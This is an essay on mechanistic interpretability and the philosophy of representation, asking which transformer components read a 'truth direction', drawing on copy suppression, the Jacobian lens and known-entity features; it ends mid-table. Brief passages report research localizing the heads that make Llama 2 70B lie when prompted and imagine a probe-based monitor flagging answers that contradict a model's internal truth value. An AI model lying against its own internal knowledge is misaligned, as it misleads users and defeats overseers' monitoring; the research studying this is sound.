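To find which components use a truth direction, a researcher would first need a task that depends on truth, such as answering "Is that correct?" or "Is that wrong?" after a statement. Each true statement should have a false counterpart that differs by only one or two tokens. The researcher would then look for the direction in two ways, since they can disagree: by fitting a regression, and by subtracting the average state for false statements from the average for true ones. If swapping the value along the direction between paired statements, at the end of each statement, reverses the model's answers, some later component uses it.

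The researcher would next list the components that could read the direction. If the truth value is present halfway through GPT-2 small, the six remaining layers contain 72 heads with three inputs each and six MLP layers, followed by the final normalization and unembedding. That makes 223 tests for each relevant position, few enough to patch every one. Testing the 18,432 individual neurons in those layers, or testing larger models, would require gradient scores first. The researcher would then test the readers that stand out both individually and in groups, hold later components fixed to reveal self-repair, and remove the part of the direction that each reader does not read. Statements that are false but widely believed, or true but negated, would help show whether the readers respond to truth or to something that usually accompanies it.

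In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) patched the residual stream between true and false statements in Llama 2 models and found that information about truth is concentrated at the end of the statement. Adding a truth direction there made the models more likely to label false statements as true. Directions computed as the difference between the average activations for true and false statements worked better than directions from regression, even though both classified statements about equally well. This would be expected if the difference between averages lies closer to the direction in which the model writes the feature. However, the added vector reached every later component, so the experiment doesn't show which of them used it.

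In *Localizing Lying in Llama*, Campbell, Ren and Guo (2023) prompted Llama 2 70B to lie about whether statements were true. When they replaced the outputs of 46 attention heads with the outputs those heads produce under an honest prompt, the model answered truthfully. The result shows that these heads' outputs affect whether the model lies. It doesn't show what the heads read, because the researchers replaced only their outputs.

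Kamath and colleagues come closest to finding a component that reads a truth feature. In their example, a model judges whether a stated fact is correct. They found some heads that attend more strongly when a property fits its subject, as yellow fits a banana, and others that attend more strongly when it doesn't. Because these heads compare features of two words, they seem to help produce a truth value and are less likely to be reading one that already exists.

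The most complete search for the components that use a direction is *Weight Patching* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which studied instructions rather than truth. It compared a base model with a version trained to follow instructions, and found a direction at one layer that separates prompts with an instruction from prompts without one. To find the direction's sources, it inserted individual heads' and neurons' weights from the trained version into the base model and measured how much of the direction returned. Components in early layers supplied the direction, and heads in the middle layers gathered it. For later layers, the paper inserted the trained version's activations and measured the change in the predicted tokens, which identified the modules that turn the instruction into a response. A module could pass this last test by reading some other difference between the two models, so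 to show that it reads the instruction direction, one would still have to remove that direction from that module's input alone.

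## Whether the consumer is one component or the whole later network

Suppose a model is given "Paris is in France. Is that correct?" and answers "yes". An attention head carries the truth value from the end of the statement to the end of the question, an MLP layer combines it with the type of question, and the unembedding turns the result into a high score for "yes". Even if path patching confirmed each step, it would not settle whether the truth value's consumer is the head, the three components together, or everything after the layer where the truth value first appeared.

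In their review *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) recommend starting from a task and identifying the user of a state as whatever process or entity uses it to perform that task. If the task is to get through a maze, the user of a mouse's spatial map is the mouse. If the task is to recognize a face, the user may be one brain area that works on the output of another. A state can therefore have several users at once. This is enough for researchers, who can choose which task to explain. On Millikan's theory, though, a consumer needs a function that comes from its own history, so a researcher's choice of task can't determine which part of the model is the consumer.

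### Four candidates

If training can give a component a function, the obvious function for the attention head is to copy the truth value to the question. It can fail, for instance by attending to the wrong position. But if an earlier layer has wrongly marked "Paris is in Peru" as true and the head copies that mark intact, the head has performed its function even though the answer is wrong. So if its function is only to copy, its success doesn't depend on whether the statement is true, and truth is not part of what the state represents for it.

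One could instead say that the head's function is to help the model answer questions about truth. Its success would then depend on truth, but only because of what the MLP layer and the unembedding do with its output. The same problem arises with hearts, which pump blood and also help keep an animal alive. A heart can pump perfectly in a starving animal, but it can't keep the animal alive.

A circuit is a better fit. The three components together produce the answer, they fail when the answer is wrong, and their success depends on whether the statement is true. They can also fail when the truth value is right, for instance if the MLP layer processes "Is that wrong?" as "Is that correct?". Baker and colleagues call this kind of error "misuse". Their example is a person wearing prism glasses who reaches to one side of an object, although the visual system still contains the information needed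 to locate it.

Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe a circuit as the part of a network that is causally responsible for its behaviour on some task. The researcher picks the task, so the circuit's boundaries depend on that choice, and training may not have treated the components as a group. The inhibition heads in GPT-2 small, for example, affect both the puzzle with two names and the shopping-list task. Training could have kept their weights because they helped with either task, with both, or with many others that no researcher has tested.

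For a direction at a given layer and position, the whole later network includes all later layers at that position and, through attention, at later positions. It has a clearer function than a single component does, which is to predict the next token, and training penalizes it whenever it gives that token a low probability. Its success depends on truth when the text is about whether something is true, but on most text it depends on other things.

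Finally, the consumer could be outside the model. A wrong answer can defeat the purposes of a person who reads it, but that person uses the word "yes" and never receives the vector. A monitoring program could use the vector itself. Suppose a company uses a probe to read the value along the truth direction, and the program raises an alarm when the model's answer disagrees with that value. The program's designers gave it a function, which it fails to perform if the value is wrong, so the value could represent truth for the program even if no component of the model reads it.

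Baker and colleagues mention a similar case, in which a security system identifies people from recordings of their brain activity, whatever that activity represents in their brains. Millikan would probably not count the monitor as a consumer, because the components that write the truth value did not develop together with it. That could change if the company trained the model with the monitor in place.

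### For and against the whole later network

The best reason to treat the whole later network as the consumer is that training scores only the final output. Even if a head copied truth values perfectly, training would not preserve this ability if later layers ignored the result. Each component's output is also another component's input. The head's copy is useful because the MLP layer uses it, and the MLP layer's output is useful because the unembedding uses it, so a full explanation of the copy's usefulness has to extend to the final output.

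The mathematics of training has the same structure. Suppose two layers remain after the truth value appears, and let *F*₁ and *F*₂ be the matrices that describe how a small change in each layer's input changes what that layer adds to the stream. The effect of a small change in the state on the final state is then

(*I* + *F*₂)(*I* + *F*₁) = *I* + *F*₁ + *F*₂ + *F*₂*F*₁

where *I* is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector as it is. The four terms are the four routes that the change can take: past both layers, through the first alone, through the second alone, and through both. With 48 layers there would be 2⁴⁸ routes, or about 281 trillion. The gradient that reaches an earlier writer contains only their sum, so the writer's weights change in response to the later network as a whole.

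One objection is that the whole later network would then be the consumer of every state at a given layer and position, whether the state concerns truth, the language of the text or the length of a line. A defender can correctly reply that a single consumer may use different states in different ways. But even if we call the whole network the consumer, explaining how it used the truth value still means describing what the head and the MLP layer did with it.

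The whole later network is also a powerful decoder. Baker and colleagues note that signals from the retina contain information about which objects are in view, and that the rest of the visual system can extract it. If information counts as usable whenever the consumer can extract it, the retina already represents objects. In a transformer, the layers after the embeddings can compute that "Paris is in France" is true. By the same standard, the embeddings would seem to represent the statement's truth before any layer has related Paris to France.

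Treating the whole later network as the consumer also draws an arbitrary boundary. If a truth value stays in the stream unchanged from layer 10 to layer 30, its consumer shrinks slightly at each layer because fewer layers remain. Training doesn't single out the layers after layer 10 either, since it adjusts the earlier layers at the same time to reduce the same loss. The argument from training therefore makes the entire model the consumer, including the components that wrote the truth value. Millikan's theory would then have no producer separate from the consumer.

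### Receivers in brains

The philosopher Rosa Cao raised a similar problem about neurons in 2012. Neuroscientists often describe neurons as sending and receiving messages about the world. Cao argued that a receiver of meaningful signals must be able to gain rewards from its environment by acting on them, and must have some flexibility in how it responds. A vervet monkey that hears an eagle alarm call meets both requirements. But a neuron's immediate surroundings are other cells, an eagle harms it only by harming the whole monkey, and whether it fires depends largely on its total input. Cao concluded that single neurons have at best a weak claim to receive information about the outside world, and that representing the world requires a receiver at the level of the organism.

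An attention head does no better on the first requirement, because the loss depends on the head only through the model's final output. It is less clear whether a head meets the second. Its weights are fixed after training, but its response to a truth value can still vary with the query, and training could have changed the weights so that the head used the same value differently. If Cao's argument carries over to transformers, the proper receiver is the whole model, the closest counterpart to the organism.

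Nicholas Shea's *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018) starts from the functions of the whole system without making the whole system the consumer of each state. On his theory, the system must have a stable function, and its internal states must stand in some relation to the world that the system can exploit, such as a correlation. A state represents whatever that relation connects it to, provided the relation helps to explain how the system performs its function. The theory doesn't require identifying one consumer first. For the truth direction, the function might be to answer questions correctly, and the relation would be the correlation between the value along that direction and the truth of statements. The head, the MLP layer and the unembedding would all appear in the explanation, but none would have to succeed or fail by itself.

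This suits a transformer, where many components can together consume a feature, but it relies more on correlation than Millikan does. If the feature's value correlates with both truth and common belief, one still has to show which correlation explains the model's correct answers.

In a reply to critics, Shea adds that content can belong to a whole range of values, as when activity rises in proportion to the quantity it represents. A truth direction could work this way if larger values along it corresponded to more probable statements. Shea's theory doesn't cover beliefs, desires or conscious states, so even if the theory applied to the truth direction, it wouldn't follow that the model believes anything.

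### Tests for information and use

Millière and Buckner describe two tests that a state should pass to count as representing a property. It passes the information test if a probe can predict the property from the state on new examples. It passes the use test if changing that information, while leaving the rest of the state alone, changes the model's behaviour in a way that fits the property.

The use test measures the final output, so under this test the consumer is the whole later network. Landau and Keren also want researchers to identify the state that carries the content, explain how it contributes to success and failure, and describe its causal role inside the model. They expect this to require finding the components that use that state.

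Even a state that passes both tests may have no capacity for error, because the tests don't solve the disjunction problem. Biologists have known for decades that part of the frog's midbrain controls its snapping at prey, but Baker and colleagues report that researchers still disagree about whether activity in that region represents frog food or small moving objects.

Millière and Buckner argue that a theory of function has to supply the standard of correctness, which then makes a further experiment possible. Suppose a model is given a singular subject and wrongly predicts a plural verb. If the probe classifies the state as plural, and shifting the state towards singular corrects the verb, the original error was probably a misrepresentation. The same test for truth would start with a wrong "yes", check whether the represented truth value was also wrong, and see whether correcting it produces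 "no". If the truth value was right, the fault lies in how the later components used it.

### A lens for the whole later network

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, started with the whole later network and then looked inside it. They worked mainly with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and wanted to find states that the model could put into words even when it didn't.

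Let *h*(*t*) be the state at some layer and at position *t*, and let *z*(*t*′) be the state after the last layer at the same or a later position *t*′. The Jacobian ∂*z*(*t*′)/∂*h*(*t*) is the matrix that describes how a small change in the first alters the second. Gurnee and colleagues computed it on 1,000 texts and averaged it over texts and positions:

*J* = average of ∂*z*(*t*′)/∂*h*(*t*)

There is one such matrix for each layer. Their method, the Jacobian lens, replaces everything after that layer with *J*, then applies the usual final normalization and the unembedding *U*:

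lens(*h*) = softmax(*U* norm(*Jh*))

The result ranks all tokens by how strongly the state disposes the model to produce them, now or later. Each token's lens vector is its row of *UJ*. If *J* were the identity matrix, the Jacobian lens would be the logit lens, which keeps only the route that bypasses the later layers. The Jacobian lens also includes the other routes, but it adds them all together, so a reading does not show which component is responsible.

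Averaging over texts separates what a state generally disposes the model to say from how the model uses it in one text. Suppose increasing the truth value raises the logit of "yes" by 2 after "Is that correct?" and lowers it by 2 after "Is that wrong?". On a single text, the Jacobian would show a strong effect on "yes", but if the two questions are equally common, the average effect is 0. Now suppose the same increase raises the logit of "true" by 3 in one text out of ten, where somebody is about to comment on the statement, and has no effect on it elsewhere. The average is 0.3, so the lens shows "true", which is a better label for the state than "yes" or "no". But if the increase had no consistent effect like this on any word, the lens would show nothing, even though the model depended on the value in every text that asked one of the questions.

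To test whether the model uses what the lens shows, Gurnee and colleagues swapped the amounts of two lens vectors in the state and left everything orthogonal to both unchanged. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers. Swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. On 50 prompts with an unspoken step like this, the swap produced the intended answer 70 per cent of the time in Sonnet 4.5.

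They also compared the lens vectors with a more ordinary probe, the average state for one unspoken concept minus the average over all the concepts. The lens vectors accounted for only about 10 to 15 per cent of the probe's variance. Exchanging only that part produced the intended answer on 61 per cent of 90 prompts, while exchanging the much larger remainder did so on 28 per cent. When the researchers held the lens part fixed, the remainder's success rate fell to 6 per cent. The later network therefore barely used most of the probe's information to produce these answers, except through the lens vectors.

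### Different uses of the same state

Many operations can use the same lens vector. Gurnee and colleagues swapped the "France" lens vector for the "China" one in prompts about the country's capital, language and continent, and the model answered each as if the prompt had been about China. They repeated this with countries, months, animals and number words, using four questions per category. The swap produced the intended answer in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when they doubled its strength. It failed most often when the original concept was only weakly present in the lens, as number words usually were.

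The same kind of change left other tasks unaffected. The researchers gave the model passages in Spanish and exchanged "Spanish" for "French" in the states at the accompanying question. When asked which language the passage was in, the model answered French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But it continued the passage in fluent Spanish and still detected an inserted French sentence. "Spanish" appeared in the lens about equally often in all these tasks. The exchange covered only the question, so the model may have continued in Spanish by attending directly to the passage.

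That explanation doesn't work for a second experiment, in which the researchers changed the state at every position. Given a passage with lines of similar length, the model can continue it and break the new line in about the right place. No number words appeared in the lens while it did this, and replacing every count in the forties with one in the sixties left the line break where it was. When a question asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared in the lens, and the same replacement changed the answer from 46 to 65. The model must have had some information about length in both cases, but it used the lens vectors only when it had to report the number or work with it.

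These differences are hard to describe if we treat the whole later network as the only consumer, because that network was the same in every task. Gurnee and colleagues found a similar division when they removed the ten strongest lens vectors at each position over a range of layers, excluding those for words the model was about to say. In the strongest version of this removal, accuracy on questions with an unspoken step fell almost to zero, while performance on multiple-choice questions and sentiment judgments hardly changed. Performance on mathematics problems fell much less when the model wrote out its steps, presumably because it could then read intermediate results from the text.

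### Finding the components behind the lens

Gurnee and colleagues asked which later components respond to lens vectors. For the MLP layers, they fed a vector into the next layer and divided the size of the output by the typical size for random directions. In the middle of the model, this gain reached roughly 10 for lens vectors but stayed near 1 for the output weights of neurons in the preceding MLP layer. They call this a first approximation, since an MLP layer's response to a direction depends on what else is in the state.

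Part of the difference probably follows from the definitions. A neuron's output weights are a write direction, while a lens vector is closer to a read direction because the derivatives in *J* contain the input weights of later neurons. An MLP layer should respond strongly to combinations of its own input weights, whatever the model uses them for. This objection applies less to a second comparison, which used directions from a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to split a model's states into interpretable parts. The directions most aligned with the lens had the highest gain, and the least aligned half stayed near the level of random directions. But sorting the directions by their alignment with the lens partly reintroduces the problem.

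The researchers looked for attention heads that relay lens vectors from one position to another. The value and output weights of such a head should amplify lens vectors more than random directions and keep the vectors distinct. To measure distinctness, one can pass the vector for "France" through the head and rank all the lens vectors by how closely they match the result. The head scores 1 if "France" comes first and 1/3 if it comes third. A head that copies everything also copies random directions, so the researchers compared each head's score on lens vectors with its score on random directions. They ranked the heads in the middle layers on both measures, judged each head by its worse rank, and called the best 1 per cent broadcast heads.

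As a control, they rotated all the lens vectors together, which preserves the angles between them, and selected heads for the rotated set in the same way. These heads scored much lower, so the original result depends on how the lens vectors are oriented relative to the weights. However, heads were selected only by what they copy, so a head that used a lens vector in its keys to decide where to attend would not count as a broadcast head.

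Setting the broadcast heads' outputs to zero had a large effect on the lens and a small one on ordinary predictions. At the most affected layers, 67 per cent of the lens's top 25 words stayed in the top 25, compared with 86 per cent when the researchers removed the same number of random heads from the same layers. The model's most likely next token changed at 5 per cent of positions, compared with 2 per cent for the random heads.

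The researchers chose these heads for their ability to copy lens vectors, so the change in the lens is not surprising. A test of the model's reports is more informative. The researchers added the lens vector for a concept such as "lightning" to the user's message, told the model that somebody might have implanted a thought, and asked what it noticed. The unchanged model named the concept at a rate of 0.54. Removing the broadcast heads lowered the rate to 0.09, while removing random heads did not reduce it. The broadcast heads therefore help carry the concept to where the model reports it. They may also carry other things, since the researchers removed their entire output. Editing only the lens vector in the heads' input would be a more precise test.

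If the broadcast heads are consumers, they resemble the head that carries a truth value to a question. They would copy "France", "lightning" and "true" in much the same way, and each copy would succeed whether or not the concept applied to anything in the world, so they are poor candidates for the component whose success depends on truth in particular. An MLP layer that combines the relayed value with the type of question is a better candidate, as is the circuit that contains both the heads and that layer. The heads could still be consumers, since Papineau points out that some consumers have the function of making further representations, but the content of what they read would depend on what later components do with their output.

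### Limits and outside responses

Gurnee and colleagues list several limits of the lens. It has vectors only for single tokens, so it might show "true" for a state but could not show "false but widely believed" as one concept. It lists concepts without showing how they belong together, so if a text contained two statements, "true" and "false" could both appear with no sign of which statement each applied to. The researchers cannot make sense of some readings, predict which tasks will depend on lens vectors, or tell whether the lens finds little in the first third of the layers because there is little to find or because the method fails there. Even in the middle layers, the lens vectors active at a given position never explain more than 10 per cent of the state's variance beyond what random vectors would explain. A component could therefore use the truth direction heavily without the lens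 showing it.

The title's "global workspace" comes from a theory of consciousness in which the brain makes a small amount of information available to many specialized processes, so information in the workspace has many consumers by definition. Anthropic invited comments from Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop the theory. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), they and their colleagues call the finding a landmark and count the wide connections of the lens vectors among the similarities to the brain. But they expect the brain's workspace to have its own neurons, with long fibres that reach distant areas, while the lens vectors are directions in the same units that carry everything else. They also point out that the brain's workspace depends on signals that travel back and forth, which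 a transformer largely lacks.

In their first draft, they asked for evidence that information enters the workspace all at once or not at all. Gurnee and colleagues then added an experiment in which they replaced a country's embedding with a mixture of two countries' embeddings. In early layers, the state changed gradually with the mixture. From a little over a third of the way through the model, it was usually close to the state for one country or the other. Components in the later layers therefore mostly received a representation of one country, even when the input was ambiguous.

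Outsiders cannot inspect Claude's weights, so replications on other models are especially valuable. A commentary in the same collection by Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, includes an independent replication of some of the findings on an open-weights model. With such a model, anyone can also change a lens vector in the input of a single MLP layer or attention head and see which answers change.

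## What a state means when several components read it

On a consumer-based theory, a state represents the condition under which its consumer's response succeeds. But two components can read the same direction and respond in opposite ways, so that one response succeeds when the other fails. If both components are consumers, the state seems to have two contents that can't both be true.

In GPT-2 small, for example, when earlier layers predict a token, they write along a direction that the unembedding uses to raise that token's score. An attention head uses the same direction to find an earlier occurrence of the token and lower the token's score.

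### Copy suppression

Given the text "All's fair in love and", the earlier layers of GPT-2 small predict "love", because words that have appeared in a text tend to appear again. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) describe how L10H7, a head in the second-to-last layer, corrects this. It reads the prediction of "love" through its query at "and", attends to the earlier "love", and writes a vector that lowers the logit of "love", which leaves more probability for "war".

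L10H7 is also one of the two heads that Wang and colleagues found to lower the score of the correct name in the puzzle with John and Mary. The mover heads predict "Mary", which occurs earlier in the text, and L10H7 lowers that name's score, but not enough to change the answer.

McDougall and colleagues first examined the head's weights. They used each token's unembedding vector as the query, and for 95.7 per cent of tokens it matched the key for the same token better than any other key. GPT-2 uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so a head that only attended to repeated tokens might also have passed this test. But the match was much weaker when they built the query from a token present in the text rather than one the model was predicting. They also calculated what the head writes when it attends to each token. For 84.7 per cent of tokens, the token itself was among the ten whose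 logits fell most.

They then ran the model on ordinary web text and removed everything L10H7 does apart from copy suppression. They kept only its attention to the 5 per cent of earlier tokens the model was predicting most strongly, and only the part of its output that lowered those tokens' scores. The remaining behaviour accounted for 76.9 per cent of the head's direct effect on the model's predictions.

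The unembedding and L10H7 read only partly the same thing, but the overlap is enough to raise the problem. When McDougall and colleagues calculated the head's attention from the unembedding directions alone, they preserved just 25 per cent of its effect, or 61 per cent after adjusting for related words and individual tokens. In the puzzle with the two names, the mover heads also write a component at right angles to the name's unembedding vector, and it affects L10H7's attention slightly more than the part along that vector does. The researchers don't know what this component represents.

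### Suppression in newer models

Heads that lower the scores of copied tokens also exist in other models, but it is less clear that they read the prediction they correct. McDougall and colleagues found weaker copy suppression in the Pythia models. A companion post, *All's Fair in Love and Love*, mentions many heads in Llama models whose weights tend to reverse what they copy, but no example in larger models as clean as L10H7.

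Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, tested such heads with prompts like "Redefine: The official language of Australia is Indonesian. The official language of Australia is". GPT-2 gave the true answer to only 4 per cent of these. When they multiplied by ten the attention that L10H7 and a similar head paid to the false word, the figure rose to 53 per cent. When the prompt contained the true answer instead, the same change lowered GPT-2's accuracy to below 70 per cent. The heads evidently make copied words less likely whether they are true or false, although earlier work had suggested that they suppress words that contradict what the model has learned. The result was similar in Pythia 6.9B, a much larger model.

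Questions with "not" provide related evidence. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) identifies five heads in Google's Gemma 3 12B that help suppress the original answer when a prompt is negated. Restoring these heads' outputs to their values without the negation undid about 21 per cent of the shift between the two answers, compared with 2 per cent for random heads. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) found that models including Llama 3.1 8B both suppress the original answer and construct a new one, and that construction matters more. Neither result shows that the suppressing heads respond to a prediction of the answer.

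*Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) describes a small model in which a suppressing head attends to the same tokens as a copying head and partly cancels its effect. The two heads work in parallel, so the suppressing head cannot read what the copying head writes. They have opposite effects on the output even though they do not both read the same prediction.

### Known and unknown entities

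Components that read the same state can also respond to it differently while depending on the same condition. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders to look for directions in Gemma 2 that distinguish known entities from unknown ones. They counted a basketball player, film, city or song as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. One direction was active on names such as "Michael Jordan" and another on names such as "Michael Joordan".

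The known-entity and unknown-entity directions affect how the model recalls facts. Certain attention heads carry facts about a name to the position where the model answers, and they attend more to known names. Adding the unknown-entity direction at a known name reduced this attention, and adding the known-entity direction increased it.

The directions also affect whether the model answers. Adding the unknown-entity direction made the chat version of the smallest Gemma 2 model refuse nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities. Altering the weights so that no component could write along this direction made refusals much rarer. The added vectors were about twice as large as the residual stream, so they may have produced states that the model never reaches on its own, but the experiment with the altered weights doesn't have this weakness. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama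 3.1 8B.

Lindsey and colleagues (2025, in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread) describe a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Features that promote an "I can't answer" response are active by default when a user asks something, and features for known entities and known answers inhibit them. Claude says Michael Jordan plays basketball but apologizes when asked about Michael Batkin, an unknown name. When the researchers activated the known-answer features for Batkin, Claude named a seemingly random sport. Some interventions had to be very strong, and activating the unknown-name features did not make Claude refuse to answer about Jordan, so the researchers think they found only part of the mechanism.

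The heads that recall facts and the mechanism for refusal both seem to depend on whether the model has stored facts about a name. Attending to the name helps if there are facts to recall, and refusing helps if there are none.

The agreement isn't perfect. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude gave the title of a famous paper that he didn't write. Lindsey and colleagues found that some of the known-entity and known-answer features were weakly active, and that strongly inhibiting them led Claude to refuse. Claude had learned facts about Karpathy, such as his field, but apparently not the title of a paper he wrote, so the state was correct for recalling those facts but misleading for deciding whether to answer.

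### Content relative to a consumer

When several components read a state, we could assign it a different content for each. In the example with "love", the state's content would be that "love" comes next for the unembedding, and that "love" doesn't come next for L10H7. The state would then be correct for one component and incorrect for the other on every text, and we could no longer ask whether the state itself was correct.

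This contradiction arises partly because we judge each reader by a single token. Suppose the model would give "love" a probability of 1 per cent without copying. Copying raises this to 60 per cent, and L10H7 then lowers it to 20 per cent. Suppose also that "love" comes next 20 per cent of the time in texts like this. If we score the model only on whether the next token is "love", the loss is as follows.

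| Probability of "love" | Loss if "love" comes next | Loss if it doesn't | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (no copying) | 4.61 | 0.01 | 0.93 |
| 60% (copying) | 0.51 | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| 20% (copying and L10H7) | 1.61 | 0.22 | 0.50 |

The copying and L10H7 both lower the loss on average, although one of them raises it on any given text. McDougall and colleagues found something similar in the real model, where L10H7 harms almost as many predictions as it helps but lowers the loss overall.

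We could therefore say that the state means "love" is more likely than it would otherwise seem when the unembedding reads it, and less likely than the copying suggests when L10H7 reads it. Both can be true of the same text. The disadvantage is that one surprising token no longer shows that the state was wrong, whereas one eagle call without an eagle does show that the call was wrong.

The Karpathy example also makes sense if a state's content is relative to the component that reads it. The state means roughly "the model has facts about this entity" to the heads that recall facts, and "the model can answer this question" to the refusal mechanism. The model had facts about Karpathy but could not answer the question, so the state was accurate only for the recall heads. This suggests that better detection of familiar names would not have prevented the mistake.

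### A condition that all consumers share

Alternatively, we could give the state a single content, the condition needed to explain why every consumer succeeds. This works fairly well for known entities, where the condition is that the model has stored facts about the entity.

It works badly for copy suppression. If we judge success by single tokens, "love" would have to both come next and not come next. If we judge by averages, the only condition the two readers share in the example is that the probability of "love" is between 1 and 60 per cent. Both readers also depend on "love" having occurred earlier in the text, but this doesn't explain why raising the score of "love" helps.

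Another problem is that a new reader could change what the state means for the old ones. Suppose a company trains a model to search the web whenever the known-entity direction is inactive. Searching helps when the web is more likely than the model to have the right answer, which may be true even for a famous person. The shared condition would then have to weaken, and the state would mean something different for the heads that recall facts, even though neither those heads nor the components that write the state had changed. Directions that very many components read would tend to have the least content.

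### What training kept the state for

Male túngara frogs call to attract females, and fringe-lipped bats follow the calls to find and eat the frogs. The bats respond reliably and benefit, but the frogs call because females respond. Millikan's theory requires producer and consumer to cooperate, so the bats don't affect what the call means. Like the bats, L10H7 may be reading a signal it didn't shape, since the predictions may exist because the unembedding uses them.

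To find out, we would need to know how the head and the predictions developed. McDougall and colleagues point out that a head may form for reasons unrelated to how it helps the finished model. They suggest that heads like L10H7 form to reduce overconfidence or to correct crude copying by earlier heads. They also consider whether these heads stop the model from repeating the current token, which may be a risk when the embedding and unembedding share a matrix, but this can't be the whole explanation because such heads also exist in models with separate matrices.

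*Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) tested versions of the Pythia models saved during training on sentences like the one about John and Mary. For a period early in training, the models favoured the repeated name. At step 2,000, Pythia 160M favoured the correct name only 32 per cent of the time. Heads that copy the repeated name were partly responsible, since replacing their outputs with averages improved the logit difference by 0.80. At the same step, the head that most suppresses the repeated name in the finished model put less than 1 per cent of its attention on that name's second occurrence. This rose to 85 per cent at step 3,000 and 93 per cent at the end of training. The suppressing heads also developed late in the 410-million and 1-billion-parameter models.

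Dahiya and Blondin then put the finished head's weights into the early version of Pythia 160M, changing nothing else. The logit difference rose from −0.75 to 0.85, about 35 per cent of the way to its final value. The early model must already have contained states that the finished head could use. This supports the idea that copying developed because another reader, most likely the unembedding, used its output, and that the suppressing head began using it later.

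But the experiments don't establish what the query of the suppressing head in Pythia reads. That head might respond to a sign that the name has been repeated, whereas L10H7 responds to a prediction. The Pythia head also helps the correct answer on this task, while L10H7 works against it.

Even if the unembedding was the original consumer, the suppressing head may have become one later. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar case in biology. Selection once favoured the forelimbs of a penguin's ancestors because they were good for flying, but flippers no longer have that function. Some philosophers therefore hold that only recent selection determines a trait's function. Pythia trained for another 141,000 steps after step 2,000, so recent training kept the copying heads in a model that also had a suppressing head.

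A state's role can change during training. When Dahiya and Blondin replaced the state at the repeated name's second occurrence with a random vector of the same size, the logit difference improved by 0.92 at step 2,000 but fell by 4.13 at the end of training. If a state's content depends on why training kept it, the state at the same position in the same sentence could have different contents at these two points.

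For known entities, the order of the uses is clearer. Ferrando and colleagues found the directions with autoencoders trained on the base version of Gemma 2, which had not yet learned to refuse questions, so refusal can't explain why the directions formed. They may have formed because they help the model recall facts. Ferrando and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may then have reused them for refusal. If so, the directions probably originally represented something closer to "the model has facts about this entity" than to "the model can answer this question".

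### Describing and directing

Millikan thinks the simplest representations both describe and direct. She calls them pushmi-pullyu representations, after a two-headed animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories. A honeybee's dance, for example, describes where the nectar is and directs other bees to fly there. The dance is correct as a description if the nectar is in that place, and it succeeds as a directive if the bees go.

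A state can have one description and several directives. A fire alarm describes a single situation but directs the people inside to leave and the fire brigade to come. The known-entity direction could work the same way. Its description would be that the model has facts about the entity, and its directives would be to attend to the name and not to refuse.

For copy suppression, we might say that the state has a different kind of content for each component that reads it. It would be an instruction for the unembedding to raise the score of "love", and a description, for L10H7, of what the model is about to predict. The conflict then seems to disappear, because an instruction doesn't contradict a report that the instruction was given.

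However, the description could hardly be false, because the state produces the prediction it is supposed to describe. Many philosophers think a state can represent something only if it can also misrepresent. The description also doesn't explain why L10H7 succeeds, since lowering the score of "love" helps only when the model is predicting it too strongly. Once we add this to the description, the state again has two contents about how likely "love" is.

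### Indeterminate content

A state may also have no determinate content. This can happen even with a single consumer. For example, there is a dispute over whether the frog's midbrain represents food or small moving objects, because selection could have favoured the frog's response for either reason.

Karen Neander gives the example of an antelope with a mutation that changes its haemoglobin. The new haemoglobin takes up more oxygen, which lets the antelope live at higher altitudes. Selection favours the mutation because of both effects, since the first leads to the second.

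The known-entity direction has this kind of indeterminacy even if it has only one reader. The model tends to have stored facts about familiar names, and stored facts tend to make questions answerable, so training could have kept the direction because it indicates familiarity, stored facts or answerability. In copy suppression, by contrast, L10H7's function could be to lower the score of "love", to make the model less overconfident or to reduce the loss, but in each case it succeeds only if "love" is less likely than the copying suggests. Choosing among these functions therefore doesn't bring L10H7 into agreement with the unembedding.

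Daniel Dennett holds the more general view that nature leaves both functions and meanings indeterminate. A state with indeterminate meaning can still be wrong. If the known-entity direction is active for an invented basketball player, the state is wrong whether it means that the name is familiar, that the model has facts about the player or that the model can answer the question. In the Karpathy example, some of these contents are true and some false, so on his view there is no fact about whether the state is wrong. This is tolerable if such cases are rare. But if we judge the readers of "love" by single tokens, one of the two contents is false every time, so the state is never definitely right or wrong.

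Relative content seems the best of these answers, provided we count only readers that helped to keep the state in place. It can explain why a state is useful to one reader and misleading to another, and it gives the state a single content when the readers' conditions are the same. Without the limit on readers, every component that happened to respond to a state would give it a new content.

### A truth direction with three readers

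The following example is invented, and no experiment has found a truth direction with its three readers. Suppose a model writes a value of 1 along the truth direction at the end of a true statement, −1 at the end of a false one and 0 when it has no evidence either way. An attention head uses this value in its keys to choose which statement to copy from. Other heads carry the value to later positions, where an MLP layer lowers the model's confidence if the value is close to 0, and the unembedding uses the value to favour "true" over "false".

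Now suppose an error adds 2 to every value. The head still works, but the unembedding and the MLP layer fail. If the head adds the value to its attention score and chooses between one true statement and one false one, it still gives the true one 88 per cent of its attention, because the two values still differ by 2. If the unembedding adds the value to the logit of "true" minus that of "false", the probability of "true" rather than "false" for the false statement rises from 27 to 73 per cent. The MLP layer receives 2 instead of 0 for an undecided statement, so it no longer lowers the model's confidence.

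Their conditions for success also differ, and none of them obviously involves truth.

| Reader | What it does | When this helps prediction |
|---|---|---|
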